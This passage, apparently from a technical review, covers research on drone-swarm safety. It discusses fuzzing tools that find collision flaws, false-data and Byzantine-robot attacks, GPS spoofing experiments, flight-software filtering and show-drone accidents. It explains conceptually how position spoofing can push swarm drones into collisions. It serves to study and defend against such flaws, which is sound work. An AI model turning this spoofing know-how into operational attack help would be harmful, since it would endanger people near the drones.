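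The size of the advantage is less certain. In this comparison, on Adaptive Swarm with four drones, the moving intruder caused failures in 90% of missions and SwarmFlawFinder in 76%, but SwarmFlawFinder's developers reported 90% in their own tests. The missions or settings may have differed, but the two SwarmFlawFinder results are as far apart as the results for the two tools. For Carnelli's algorithm, Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild SwarmFlawFinder from its published description because the code was not available.

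The two tools also find different flaws. On Adaptive Swarm, the moving intruder found 24 distinct flaws and SwarmFlawFinder found 20. Among the 24, Zhou and colleagues count all 17 of SwarmFlawFinder's collision flaws but none of the three that stall or slow the swarm. They explain that the mission has many obstacles, so the distance rule dominates the score and drones crash before time runs out. The reversed sign in the printed goal margin would have the same effect. A designer who cares about stalled missions would therefore have to change the weights or use both tools.

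To see what each part contributes, Zhou and colleagues switched off the centrality score, the guidance by robustness, or both. These are the failures in 2,000 missions of Adaptive Swarm with four drones:

| Placement of the intruder | Random drone | Drone with the highest centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 278 | 373 |
| Lowest robustness | 514 | 1,803 |

As with SwarmFuzzGraph, the two parts achieve much more together than separately. This may be because the full version updates its choice of drone during the flight. If the version without centrality picks a new random drone at each step, its intruder keeps switching between drones and has little time to affect any of them. Testing a version that stays with one random drone would show how much centrality itself adds.

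Zhou and colleagues also criticise the amount of computation SwarmFlawFinder's measure needs, which they say grows exponentially with the size of the swarm and the length of the mission. In their own example, a mission with 15 drones needs 1,400 × 19 extra simulations, one for each object at each step. That is many simulations, but the number grows in proportion to the number of steps and objects, not exponentially.

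### False data within sensor noise

False data is closer to GPS spoofing than an intruder is, because the drones react to something that is not there, whereas an intruder is a real object that the swarm is right to avoid. In *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025) present Raven, a tool that looks for small pieces of false data that make robots leave their paths or collide. Four of them had earlier helped develop PGFuzz.

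Raven uses temporal logic to describe the outcome to search for, such as a robot being herded to one side. It searches with stochastic optimisation, a family of methods that try partly random inputs and use the results to choose better ones. These methods need no formula for how the flight depends on the input, so they avoid the derivatives that SwarmFuzzGraph's gradient descent requires.

The search must keep the displacement and the number of injections small. The false data must also stay within the range of normal sensor noise and be consistent over space and time.

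The last condition makes Raven's test stricter than those of Yao and colleagues. Their simulator adds the whole spoofing offset between one GPS reading and the next. At 100 readings a second, a jump of 5 metres implies a speed of 500 metres per second, which no drone can reach. A receiver or flight controller that checked for impossible movements could reject such a jump, but Raven's findings do not depend on the robots accepting one.

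Yeke and colleagues tested two collision-avoidance methods, ORCA and GLAS. ORCA stands for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance. Each robot uses the position and velocity of a neighbour to work out which velocities would bring the two too close within a set time. If they are on course for a collision, the method finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent it, and each robot makes half of that change. For a neighbour *j*, robot *i* may choose any velocity *v* that satisfies

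(*v* − (*v*ᵢ + ½·*u*))·*n* ≥ 0

where *v*ᵢ is its current velocity, *u* is the smallest sufficient change, and *n* is the direction pointing out of the set of dangerous velocities. Every neighbour adds one such condition. The robot then picks the permitted velocity closest to the one it would prefer. In a crowd there may be no permitted velocity, in which case it picks the one that violates the conditions least.

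GLAS uses a neural network trained to imitate a central planner that has every robot's position, but in flight the network receives only the relative positions of the robot's goal and of nearby robots and obstacles. A separate safety function takes over as a collision becomes likely. That function uses the same relative positions as the network, so a false position reaches both.

Neither ORCA nor GLAS includes a pull that keeps a formation together. Yao and colleagues attribute swarm propagation vulnerabilities mainly to such a pull, so results for these two methods help show whether false positions are also dangerous without it.

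An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen in ORCA. Two drones fly towards each other on parallel tracks 0.8 metres apart but need 1.0 metre to pass safely. With correct data, each moves 0.1 metres aside. If one drone's position is wrong by 0.3 metres in the outward direction, the tracks seem to be 1.1 metres apart, so neither drone moves and they collide. If the error points inward instead, the tracks seem to be 0.5 metres apart, and each drone moves 0.25 metres aside. A third drone flying alongside with 0.1 metres to spare then has to give way too, even though its own position and its neighbour's are correct.

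According to Yeke and colleagues, a single injection of false data can push robots off their paths or make them collide. They evaluated Raven on a numerical simulator, a high-fidelity simulator and real Crazyflie drones, quadcopters small enough to fly in a room. They traced the results to five design flaws in the two methods and proposed countermeasures.

This is the strongest independent support for the findings of Yao and colleagues. It comes from another group, covers other control methods, and uses false data small enough to pass for noise. It does not confirm the success rates from SwarmLab, because an error within sensor noise can be much smaller than 5 metres, and the risk of collision depends on the size of the error relative to the space between drones.

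### False messages from an untrustworthy robot

In *An Investigation of Byzantine Threats in Multi-Robot Systems*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume a more powerful attacker, who fully controls one robot and can use it to send any message to the others. They exclude sensor spoofing.

Their fuzzer first traces the messages robots send each other, which cover position and speed, status, maps, bids for tasks, goals and planned paths. It then drops messages or changes their contents within the permitted range and runs the mission in a simulator. A test fails if the system breaks a requirement written in signal temporal logic. Requirements can be general, such as keeping a safe distance or finishing in time, or specific to one task, such as mapping enough of a building. The fuzzer keeps the changes that bring the system closer to breaking a requirement.

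Deng and colleagues tested five typical jobs, including navigation, exploration and flying or driving in formation, and found three kinds of attack. In the first, an untrustworthy robot takes tasks and leaves them undone. In navigation, for example, a central computer gives each task to the nearest idle robot. The untrustworthy robot reports that it is idle and closest to every target, so it receives all the tasks. Of the other two kinds, one corrupts a shared map and the other alters instructions that one robot passes to the next.

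The consequences were often worse than losing a robot. In groups of three to five, a robot that did nothing lengthened the navigation mission by 12% to 26%, while a robot that reported a false position and status stopped it. In exploration under a central computer, the same false reports lengthened the mission by 31% to 56%, because the computer assigns several tasks at once and one robot cannot take them all.

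GPS spoofing alone would not reproduce the navigation result, because the attack also requires a robot that does not attempt its assigned task. A spoofed drone might wrongly report that it is closest to a target and receive the wrong task, but it would still try to complete that task.

None of the three kinds of attack involved a collision, even though the fuzzer checked the safety distance and could falsify positions. This is probably because most of the simulated robots carried a laser rangefinder and could detect obstacles and each other directly. Deng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the results of Yao and colleagues, who caused crashes in algorithms that used no such sensor.

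The formation task more closely resembles swarm propagation vulnerabilities. Even a robot that stood still distorted the formation, because the others positioned themselves relative to it, as they would relative to a target drone with a false position.

### Collisions without an attacker

*Swarmbug* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2021) studies swarms that crash because of unsuitable settings. The tool starts from a failed mission and uses the degree of causal contribution to find the object that most influenced the drone before the crash. It changes one setting at a time to strengthen or weaken that influence, then tests each promising change in thousands of varied missions and ranks the successful changes by how little they alter the swarm's behaviour.

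In one example, four drones fly under Adaptive Swarm with correct position data and no attacker. A moving obstacle forces one drone towards its neighbour, which then has to avoid two drones and the obstacle while holding its place in the formation. These demands nearly cancel each other out, so the neighbour hardly moves and the obstacle hits it.

Swarmbug also made drones running SwarmLab's version of the potential-field algorithm crash without spoofing. In a swarm of 20, some drones hit an obstacle after safely passing an earlier one. Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2021) found that doubling one distance setting prevented failure in 99% of test missions, and cutting the reference speed by 80% prevented it in 93%. Yao and colleagues used other missions, in which no drone collided until they added spoofing. But the Swarmbug result shows that this algorithm's safety depends heavily on its settings,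 so better tuning may prevent some of the collisions found by spoofing and cause others.

SwarmLab's version of the flocking algorithm had a bug that made all the drones vanish at the start of a mission, so Jung and colleagues did not test it. Since Yao and colleagues replaced some of SwarmLab's files, anyone repeating their experiments should check which version they are running.

### Causes that recur

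The most common cause of failure across the studies is that a drone adds up several pushes and pulls, and the sum sends it towards an obstacle. SwarmFlawFinder found this in Adaptive Swarm. When the intruder flew between two drones, the leader's push away from the intruder and pull towards its destination together outweighed its push away from a moving obstacle. This cause accounted for 502 of the 1,554 failures. Zhou and colleagues found similar conflicts in the same algorithm. In Howard's algorithm, they found that the pull towards the next destination outweighed obstacle avoidance after a sharp turn.

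SwarmFlawFinder also found a flaw that closely matches Yao and colleagues' explanation. In Adaptive Swarm, a drone's pull back to the group grows with distance, so a separated drone may fly straight into a wall to rejoin the others. A false position that makes neighbours appear too far away could increase the same pull. The flaw caused only 18 failures, perhaps because an intruder rarely separates a drone that far.

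Another recurring problem is that a group waits for a member that will never finish its task. SocraticSwarm gave tasks to drones that had already crashed and waited for them indefinitely. The robots that Deng and colleagues tested waited in much the same way for a robot that sent false information. Both groups needed a way to take a task back.

In three of the four algorithms tested with SwarmFlawFinder, drones reacted weakly to nearby objects, which mostly slowed the mission. Both tools that use intruders found that, in Carnelli's algorithm, a drone dodging one object did not check its new path for another.

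Some flaws are specific to one program. The leader in Adaptive Swarm had no code for avoiding its own followers, because the developers expected it to always fly ahead of them. It also measured the swarm's progress by the average position of all the drones, so it could fly on while one was stuck behind a wall. Such mistakes are easier to correct than a conflict between goals, and they are weak evidence about other swarms.

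The studies overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of tools suggests. *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis* (Jung, 2024) presents the work on debugging settings and on finding logic flaws as parts of one doctoral project, built on the same measure of influence. Zhou and colleagues are a separate group, but two of their three algorithms had already been tested with SwarmFlawFinder and the third with Swarmbug. Conflicts between goals in Adaptive Swarm are therefore well established, but the evidence that they are common in other swarms comes from fewer algorithms.

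The definition of failure also affects what a tool finds. In Carnelli's algorithm, all the drones start from one point and collide as they spread out. Zhou and colleagues stopped counting those collisions because the algorithm was not designed to prevent them. Jung and colleagues counted collisions between drones and reported three distinct flaws of this kind.

### Fixes that trade collisions for standstills

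One remedy for conflicting goals is to make drones avoid obstacles more strongly. In Adaptive Swarm, doubling the distance at which a drone starts to react to obstacles reduced the collisions SwarmFlawFinder found from 708 to 78, but it reduced missions that stalled or ran late only from 846 to 743.

When Jung and colleagues applied all their fixes to Adaptive Swarm together, the fuzzer found no more collisions, but 104 missions still stalled or ran late. One fix made the drones wait for slower members and another made them avoid obstacles more strongly, so the whole swarm could get stuck near an obstacle. Halving the increase in two settings solved this, and another 24 hours of fuzzing found no failures. Jung and colleagues measured an overhead of 11.4% for this algorithm with all the fixes applied.

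Swarmbug reports the same conflict in Adaptive Swarm. Doubling the priority of obstacle avoidance prevented failure in 96% of test missions, but drones often stopped or flew backwards when they detected an obstacle far away. Designers who tune a swarm against spoofing should count standstills as well as collisions, because settings that prevent collisions may cause standstills instead.

### What indoor flights confirm

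Several groups reproduced some of their findings with real robots. For SwarmFlawFinder, Jung and colleagues flew four drones that carried a load on strings. An intruder drove one of them into a moving obstacle, and the whole group fell to the ground. In other flights, the leader pushed a follower into a wall, and a drone stuck behind a wall delayed the swarm. Zhou and colleagues made a drone swerve away from an intruder and into a neighbouring drone.

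All of these flights used Adaptive Swarm. They confirm that conflicts between its goals can bring down real aircraft and are not produced by the simulator's physics. The flights demonstrated selected cases, so they do not show how often such crashes would happen. Raven's flights with Crazyflies extend the evidence to false data and other control methods.

Deng and colleagues used three wheeled robots in a 2.5 by 5 metre maze. A robot that reported a false position and status again stopped the navigation mission completely. When a central computer directed exploration, the false reports lengthened the mission by 28%, compared with 31% to 56% in simulation. This is good agreement for task-assignment failures, which depend more on messages than on flight dynamics.

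Jung and colleagues tested two reaction distances on six real Crazyflies, which flew in a space of 3 by 4 metres along paths computed by Adaptive Swarm. The drones completed the mission with Swarmbug's setting of 0.6 metres. They then flew with 0.4 metres, a value picked by hand that had passed 200 simulated missions without a crash, and two of them collided.

In an accurate simulation, 200 successes in a row would make a failure rate above about 1.5% unlikely, so the simulation probably left out something important, though the crash could have been bad luck. The recorded flight paths wavered around the planned ones, which Jung and colleagues attribute to aerodynamics and noise. The simulations by Yao and colleagues also leave out wind and sensor noise, so a mission that passes their fuzzers with little clearance could still end in a collision outdoors.

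## Flight and radio tests of GPS spoofing

In the simulations by Yao and colleagues, one drone's GPS position jumps by exactly 5 or 10 metres while the other drones' positions stay correct. Experiments with real receivers confirm that spoofing works on commercial drones, but the error it causes is harder to control than this. No published experiment appears to have spoofed one member of a flying swarm by radio and recorded how the others reacted. Abima, Bashir and colleagues, in *A survey on GNSS spoofing attacks on UAV swarms*, also find that research has concentrated on single drones. (GNSS is the general term for systems such as GPS and Galileo, and a UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle.)

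### Spoofing a single drone

In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (2022), Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues sent false GPS signals to popular DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber. They tested whether these signals alone could fully control a drone's movements, given that it may also carry vision sensors and other navigation aids. The drones were vulnerable, but complete control required carefully adjusting the signals in real time.

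The positioning equation helps explain why. If all the false satellite signals come from one transmitter, they reach the receiver along the same path. When the receiver moves 30 metres further from the transmitter, every pseudorange grows by 30 metres, which changes the receiver's computed clock error but not its computed position. A spoofed receiver therefore reports the position encoded in the false signals, wherever it actually is.

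A constant offset is hard to produce on a moving drone because the false signals have to follow the drone's true path, including its reaction to the spoofing. Suppose the signals describe a drone flying straight ahead, 5 metres to the right of the real drone's route. The real drone steers left to correct the error, but its reported position stays 5 metres to the right, so it keeps steering left. If it moves sideways at 1 m/s, the gap between its true and reported positions grows from 5 to 15 metres in 10 seconds. In the simulator, the reported position moves with the drone, so the drone stops correcting after about 5 metres.

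SwarmFuzzBinary starts the spoofing at 0 seconds so that an attacker would not have to track the swarm. The attacker would still have to know the target drone's position throughout the spoofing to keep the offset constant. Yao and colleagues assume the attacker knows the planned trajectory, but that trajectory does not include the drone's reaction to the spoofing.

The less controlled kind of spoofing could be worse for the other drones in the swarm. In the simple model of a settled formation, a constant 5-metre offset in a swarm of five shifts each of the other drones by only 1 metre, because the target drone does most of the correcting. If the target's reported position does not change as it moves, the other drones make the whole correction, and each shifts by 5 metres. The model ignores obstacles and the pull of the destination, but a designer could easily test this case by giving the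 target drone a fixed false path in the simulator.

Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft* that the most common spoofing pattern worldwide is a false track that runs in circles of various sizes and speeds. They simulated several patterns on a drone and found that some made it crash, which an independent source of heading helped prevent. SwarmFuzzBinary would have difficulty with circular tracks because its search assumes that longer spoofing moves the victim drone steadily to one side.

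### Outdoor tests at Jammertest

Outdoor spoofing tests are rare because most countries strictly limit transmissions on satellite-navigation frequencies. The largest open event is Jammertest, which Norwegian authorities hold every year on the Arctic island of Andøya. GIM International's *Jammertest returns to Andøya for large-scale GNSS resilience trials* lists the 2026 event for 14 to 18 September. During the week, participants test their equipment against hundreds of jamming and spoofing attacks, according to the European Space Agency's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026).

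*Jammertest* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of spoofing. In coherent spoofing, the false signals continue the genuine ones with only a very slight shift. In incoherent spoofing, the receiver suddenly picks up a different combination of satellites, which makes the attack easier to detect. Neither matches the simulated offset exactly, because coherent spoofing lacks the sudden 5-metre jump and in incoherent spoofing the receiver may lose its position before the false one appears.

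TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying into the sea* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which false signals gradually moved the test site's reported position into the Norwegian Sea. Despite the headline, the helicopter had a different false track of tight, overlapping turns. The process took about 20 times as long as a simulated swarm mission, but the test demonstrated gradual spoofing and does not establish a minimum time for an attack.

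Jammertest may already have exposed weaknesses in swarms that only participants know about. The organisers do not collect information about participants' vulnerabilities and rely on them to publish what they find. A manufacturer can return the next year to check a repair without disclosing the fault.

### A simulated swarm that spreads out

*Breaking the Formation* (Ranganathan, Belfki and Closas, 2024) studies spoofing in a drone swarm, but only in simulation, and assumes that the false signals have already taken over a receiver. The results are still useful because the swarm uses a different kind of control algorithm.

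The drones use Lloyd's algorithm to spread out and monitor an area. Each drone works out its Voronoi cell (the points closer to it than to any other drone), flies to the centre of that cell, and repeats both steps until all the cells are about the same size.

A drone that reports a false position moves its neighbours by shifting the boundaries between their regions. Suppose three drones are at 15, 45 and 75 metres along a 90-metre line, so that each watches 30 metres. If the middle drone reports a position of 55 metres, the boundaries move from 30 and 60 metres to 35 and 65. The outer drones then fly to 17.5 and 77.5 metres. The 10-metre offset has moved each neighbour by 2.5 metres, although the algorithm has no rule that attracts drones to each other.

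Ranganathan and colleagues falsified positions for one to three rounds of the calculation, starting from ten arrangements. In some arrangements, a single false round more than tripled the time the swarm took to settle. The total distance flown rose by up to nearly 400%. Small deviations from the true position, the case most like the offsets in the fuzzing studies, at most doubled the distance. The swarm sometimes settled faster with spoofing, though not necessarily in an arrangement that covered the area well.

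The study shows that a brief error in one position can disturb drones that use neither of the algorithms Yao and colleagues tested. Its main measures were settling time and distance flown, so it does not establish how often such a swarm would crash.

### Spoofing one drone but not its neighbours

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that false signals might reach other drones in the swarm, but argue that those at least two metres from the target can remain unaffected. They credit this finding to "Zeng et al.", although the reference number leads to a different paper. The two-metre figure matches a passage in *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* (2018), a study of car navigation by Zeng, Liu and colleagues.

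In that experiment, the transmitter and the phone were inside the same car. Zeng, Liu and colleagues calculated that the signal two metres outside the car would be too weak to capture any GPS receiver. The calculation included shielding by the car's metal body, which a drone in open air does not have. It was a safety precaution for other road users, not a measurement with a second receiver.

The same study measured the spoofing range between two parked cars. The phone accepted the false signals in every attempt at distances up to 40 metres, in 80% of attempts at 50 metres, and in none at 60 metres. Parking three more cars between the two made little difference. The range depends on the transmitter, so these distances are not general limits. But the drones that Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew were 12 to 30 metres apart on average, so a signal with a 40-metre range could reach several of them.

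Distance alone does little to limit a ground transmitter's effect to one drone. A signal that spreads equally in all directions weakens with the square of the distance. If the target drone is 50 metres from the transmitter and its neighbour is 60 metres from it, the neighbour receives (50/60)², or 69%, of the power that reaches the target.

Movement also makes spoofing harder, because a drone may leave the affected zone before its receiver accepts the false signals. At 2 m/s, a drone crosses a zone four metres wide in two seconds. In the tests with parked cars, the phone took 35 to 62 seconds on average to accept the false signals, longer than the whole period of spoofing in most of the successful simulations. It then kept following them for 15 minutes while the car drove in circles. So a moving receiver can stay spoofed, but in that test the transmitter remained about 15 metres away. Coherent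 spoofing avoids an abrupt takeover, but its signals must match the genuine ones at the drone's changing position.

If the spoofed signals reach several drones, all the receivers compute the same position, even if they are 20 metres apart. *Jamming*, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), describes this effect when someone receives real satellite signals in one place and retransmits them in another. The flocking algorithm could not respond sensibly, because two drones that report the same position have no defined direction in which to repel each other. A simple check for drones that report impossibly close positions could detect the problem.

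*GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate form of spoofing that moves a whole group of receivers while preserving the distances between them. The GPS distances between drones would still be correct, but every drone would be in the wrong place relative to the obstacles on its map. A 5-metre shift could take the whole formation into a tower. This is serious, but a designer can find the problem by testing a single drone, without a swarm fuzzer.

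The radio experiments therefore do not show that anyone can spoof one drone in a moving swarm without affecting its neighbours. The simulations are still useful because they show what happens when one drone has a wrong position for any reason, such as spoofing, a faulty receiver or a signal reflected off a building.

### What flight software does with a sudden jump

Flight software rarely steers by raw GPS readings. It usually combines them with data from accelerometers and gyroscopes in a Kalman filter, which works as follows:

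1. The filter uses the motion sensors to predict the drone's position, *p*.
2. When a GPS reading *z* arrives, the filter calculates the difference *z* − *p*.
3. If the difference is much larger than the expected errors can explain, the filter rejects the reading.
4. Otherwise, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading, to *p* + *K*·(*z* − *p*).

The weight is *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the GPS reading. The larger *R* is relative to *P*, the less each reading moves the estimate.

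Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the GPS reading has one of 1.5 metres (these numbers are invented but plausible). Then *K* is 0.25/2.5, or 0.1, and the difference between the prediction and the reading normally has a standard deviation of about 1.6 metres. A filter that rejects differences above five standard deviations would accept a jump of 5 metres, which is 3.2 standard deviations, and reject a jump of 10 metres, which is 6.3.

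Even the accepted jump shifts the position estimate gradually. With five GPS readings a second and a constant *K*, the estimate has moved 2.0 metres after one second, 3.3 metres after two and 4.6 metres after five. If the drone sends its neighbours the filtered position, they see it slide sideways. A real filter also corrects its velocity estimate, so the drone would report a slightly wrong velocity during the slide.

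The simulations by Yao and colleagues apparently pass the full offset to the control algorithm. A filter would change their results most for the potential-field algorithm, because the dangerous spoofing lasted only 1.15 seconds on average. In the example above, a 5-metre offset lasting that long would produce an error of just over 2 metres. Under the flocking algorithm, dangerous spoofing lasted 8 to 10 seconds on average, long enough for most of a 5-metre offset to pass through the filter.

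A filter cannot reject GPS for long, because small errors in the motion sensors add up. An acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² becomes a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 10 metres after 20. Depending on the program and its settings, the drone then either adopts the new GPS position or treats GPS as failed and switches to an emergency routine, such as hovering. A drone that suddenly stops endangers the drones behind it, and neither fuzzer simulates this reaction.

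Tests on real drones show that combining sensors does not make a drone immune to spoofing. In a University of Texas experiment described by GPS World, researchers spoofed a drone whose Kalman filter combined GPS with motion sensors, an altimeter and a magnetometer. The commercial drones that Sathaye and colleagues tested in a chamber also followed false signals. These results support the assumption that a drone will eventually follow its GPS, but not that it will do so immediately.

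### Could ordinary GPS error cause the same crashes?

Yao and colleagues argue that GPS offsets of up to 10 metres can be mistaken for ordinary GPS error. If so, ordinary error might make swarms crash without any attacker. If errors that large are in fact rare, detectors could use a lower threshold. The simulations contain no GPS noise, so they cannot show which is true.

A targeted fuzzer searches for the most harmful drone, direction and timing, while ordinary errors occur at random. The random fuzzer in the 2023 study gives a rough idea of the difference. With five drones and a 10-metre offset, it found eight collisions in 100 missions and averaged 19.52 attempts per mission. If each attempt was one flight, a random error of this kind caused a collision in about one flight in 240. That would be a poor safety record for a delivery service if such errors were common, but it is far below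 the targeted fuzzer's 49% success rate.

The other reply is that neighbouring receivers share much of their error, so only the part specific to each drone affects the gap between them. If each drone's total error has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the shared part has one of 1.8 metres, the individual part has a standard deviation of √(2² − 1.8²), or 0.87 metres, because variances add. The error in the gap between two drones then has a standard deviation of about 1.2 metres. An offset of 5 metres is therefore 2.5 standard deviations for a single position but about four for the gap.

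This reply is convincing under open sky, where most of the error comes from the satellites and the atmosphere. It is weaker in a city, where reflections from buildings affect each receiver differently and two drones on opposite sides of a tower may not receive the same satellites. But a 10-metre offset is also most likely to pass as normal in a city, so errors in individual receivers large enough to disturb a swarm would occur there without any attacker.

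Yao and colleagues advise developers to consider sensor noise when they tune a swarm. A direct test of its effect would be to record GPS errors from several receivers flying close together, over a field and in a city, and replay them in the simulated missions without spoofing. Counting the collisions would show how much of the danger is specific to an attack. Independent random noise for each drone would be unsuitable because it would leave out the error that nearby receivers share and exaggerate the errors in the distances between drones.

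### Centimetre-level positioning

Some swarms use real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), in which corrections from a base station help to reduce the error to a few centimetres. Besides timing the satellites' code, an RTK receiver measures the radio wave that carries it, which has a wavelength λ of about 19 centimetres for the main civilian GPS signal. Leaving out clock and atmospheric errors, the distance to the satellite is

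distance = λ·(*N* + φ)

The receiver can measure φ, the fraction of a wave, to within a few millimetres, but it cannot directly measure *N*, the number of whole waves. It subtracts the base station's measurements of the same signals from its own, then searches for the whole numbers that best fit the measurements from all the satellites.

With RTK, a 5-metre offset would no longer look normal. If a drone's usual error is 2 centimetres, the offset is 250 times as large, so a detector could use a much lower threshold. But RTK does not authenticate the satellite signals. It also lets drones fly closer together, which leaves less room for any error.

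A swarm may be most vulnerable when only some of its drones have corrected positions. If one drone loses its link to the base station, or cannot determine the whole numbers of carrier wavelengths near a building, it falls back to ordinary GPS while the others keep their corrected positions. The error that all the drones would otherwise have shared then distorts the spacing between this drone and its neighbours. This resembles the simulated offset but occurs without an attacker. Designers can test for it with either fuzzer, using the difference between corrected and uncorrected positions as the offset.

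### How well simulation predicts real failures

In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), Timperley, Afzal and colleagues examined 228 bugs that developers had fixed in ArduPilot. They concluded that only ten required physical hardware to trigger or observe, and only 22 depended on the environment. Most could therefore have shown up in a fairly simple simulation, which is a good reason to test flight software in simulation before the first flight.

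The study by Timperley and colleagues is weaker support for the fuzzers' results. It counted obstacles, wind and unreliable sensors as environmental factors, and a swarm propagation vulnerability depends on at least two of these. Such a vulnerability therefore belongs with the 22 bugs that require the most from a simulator. Their test tool did not cover sensor failures or GPS interruptions.

The study also started from known bugs and tested whether a simulator could reproduce them. Similarly, after the ExoMars lander crashed in 2016, investigators recreated the conditions in simulation, and the simulated lander crashed too. Swarm designers instead need evidence of how often collisions predicted by a simulator happen in flight. Other groups reproduced selected failures in indoor flights, but those flights did not depend on satellite reception.

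### A flight test that would settle the matter

A convincing test could examine the control algorithm separately from the radio signals. Testing the algorithm doesn't require transmitting fake GPS signals. The swarm flies outdoors with its normal receivers and filters, and software on the target drone adds the offset to the GPS readings before they reach the filter. To prevent damage from a predicted collision, the obstacle exists only on the drones' map, and the drones fly at different heights while the algorithm uses only their horizontal positions.

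The five-drone mission in the documentation of the fuzzer's code would be a good first test, because the documentation gives the timing of the spoofing and the expected clearance. Researchers should fly this mission and others, including some in which the fuzzers found nothing, several times with and without the offset. They should compare the predicted and measured clearance as well as count collisions, since a breeze could be enough to prevent a narrow collision. An independent tracking system would have to supply the true positions.

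Before flying, the researchers could run the same missions in simulation with real flight software. One of the two simulators that Ranganathan and colleagues built already gives each drone its own copy of an autopilot. This test would not risk any drones, and if the collisions disappear, the filter is a likely reason.

The second part requires an authorised site such as Andøya. Drones that navigate without satellites could fly with the spacing of a real swarm, carrying GPS receivers that play no part in navigation, and record each receiver's output during spoofing. This would show how many neighbours the false signals affect and how the error changes over time. Replaying the recordings in the first test would then show whether real spoofing causes the collisions predicted using a constant offset. If the signals always captured several drones at once, swarm propagation vulnerabilities would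 matter less because of spoofing and more because faulty receivers and lost corrections could trigger them.

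## Incidents and deployed systems

Most of the public record on large groups of drones comes from light shows. These shows fly hundreds of drones in front of a crowd, so accidents rarely go unnoticed, and official investigators have examined several.

### The Hong Kong show of 2018

In October 2018, 46 of 100 drones fell during a performance over Victoria Harbour at the Hong Kong Wine and Dine Festival. McCarthy, Zheng and Tsang, in *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming that caused 46 drones*, put the damage at HK$1 million (US$127,500) or more. Anthony Lau, executive director of the Hong Kong Tourism Board, said that the drones had technology to guide them back to their starting point, but that the signals were so strong that many dropped.

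The organisers attributed the incident to jamming. The South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled* reported that an initial police investigation ruled out hacking. The newspaper's editorial, *Lessons to be learned from Hong Kong drones fiasco*, noted that the first two evenings had gone to plan and predicted that any culprits would be hard to find. Two successful evenings make a basic design fault less likely but do not prove jamming. Even if the organisers were right, the incident involved jamming, not spoofing.

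GPS interference can also be natural. In 2024, Hong Kong organisers cancelled a drone show on the eve of National Day an hour after it should have started. The South China Morning Post reported that they blamed a solar storm that had disturbed the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the atmosphere that GPS signals pass through.

### How show drones are controlled

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes a typical system in its report on a 2023 accident in Melbourne, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*. It works as follows:

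1. Before the show, designers give every drone its own path, a list of waypoints with a time and a light colour for each.
2. The crew uploads the paths to the drones from a ground computer.
3. In flight, each drone compares its position with the waypoint for that moment and steers towards it. RTK corrections make the position accurate to centimetres.
4. The ground computer shows an error if a drone is more than 0.8 metres from where it should be. The pilot can then order drones to hold their position, return or land.

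The Melbourne drones flew as close as about 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors to detect each other. They avoided collisions only by each being at its planned position at the planned time.

These commands do not depend on neighbours' positions, so show drones cannot suffer from swarm propagation vulnerabilities. A spoofed show drone can still bring down another by flying into it. If the drones are 1.5 metres apart, a spoofing offset of 5 metres could send it across the paths of several neighbours. The drone it hits would be in its planned position, whereas the victim drone in the simulations goes off course itself.

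Position errors on the ground computer would give only limited warning of spoofing. When a false offset begins, the drone appears out of place and triggers an error. It then flies to where its reported position matches the waypoint, and the error clears even though the drone is now 5 metres off its path.

### Show accidents since 2022

Official investigators in Australia, Britain and the United States have recorded at least seven accidents and incidents involving groups of show drones since the end of 2022:

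| Place and date | Drones | What happened | Cause | Role of satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, December 2022 | 400 | 2 fell | Probably a gust of wind | None found |
| Near Bath, May 2023 | 638 | Several left formation | Flat batteries in a controller | None found |
| Melbourne, July 2023 | 500 | 427 lost in the water | Wind above the drones' limit | Ruled out |
| Orlando, December 2024 | 500 | About 48 crashed | Launch file not sent (preliminary) | None reported |
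| Durham, March 2025 | 540 | 1 flew away and fell | Vibration, perhaps from a worn motor | Wrong position estimate, no spoofing |
| London, August 2025 | 700 | 16 collided and fell | Late start after a poor radio link | None reported |
| Sydney, May 2026 | About 1,000 | 89 lost | Operator blames radio interference | Reduced position accuracy |

Of the seven incidents, only the one in Melbourne had a full independent investigation. The British entries rely largely on what operators told the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), which warns that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of its shortest records.

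In Melbourne, the wind reached 18.5 metres per second, more than twice the drones' limit of 8. The drones ran their motors at full power and tilted by up to 53 degrees to hold their position, but most sank into the harbour. The ground computer displayed the wind speed, but neither pilot knew it had this function.

The ATSB ruled out spoofing because the drones' positions on the ground computer matched those in security camera footage. The comparison was incomplete because another window covered the computer's map once the swarm had set off for the show area, where most of the damage occurred. It would probably also have missed an error of a few metres in one drone's position. These limits hardly matter here because the wind explains the accident well enough, but the same check could miss the kind of spoofing that Yao and colleagues simulated.

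In the Orlando accident, a falling drone hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew had not sent the file containing the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly and collided as they moved into their first picture. The whole show was also rotated by 7 degrees, which put its boundary too close to the audience. That rotation displaces a drone flying 50 metres from the centre by about 6 metres, so a mistake in a data file can displace drones as much as the simulated spoofing does.

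A late start can have a similar effect. In the London test of August 2025, 17 drones missed the start command and received it later (AAIB, 2025). A drone that starts two seconds late on a path flown at 3 m/s is 6 metres behind its planned position. Sixteen drones collided and fell, and another ten returned to the start. At least nine of these 26 drones had started on time.

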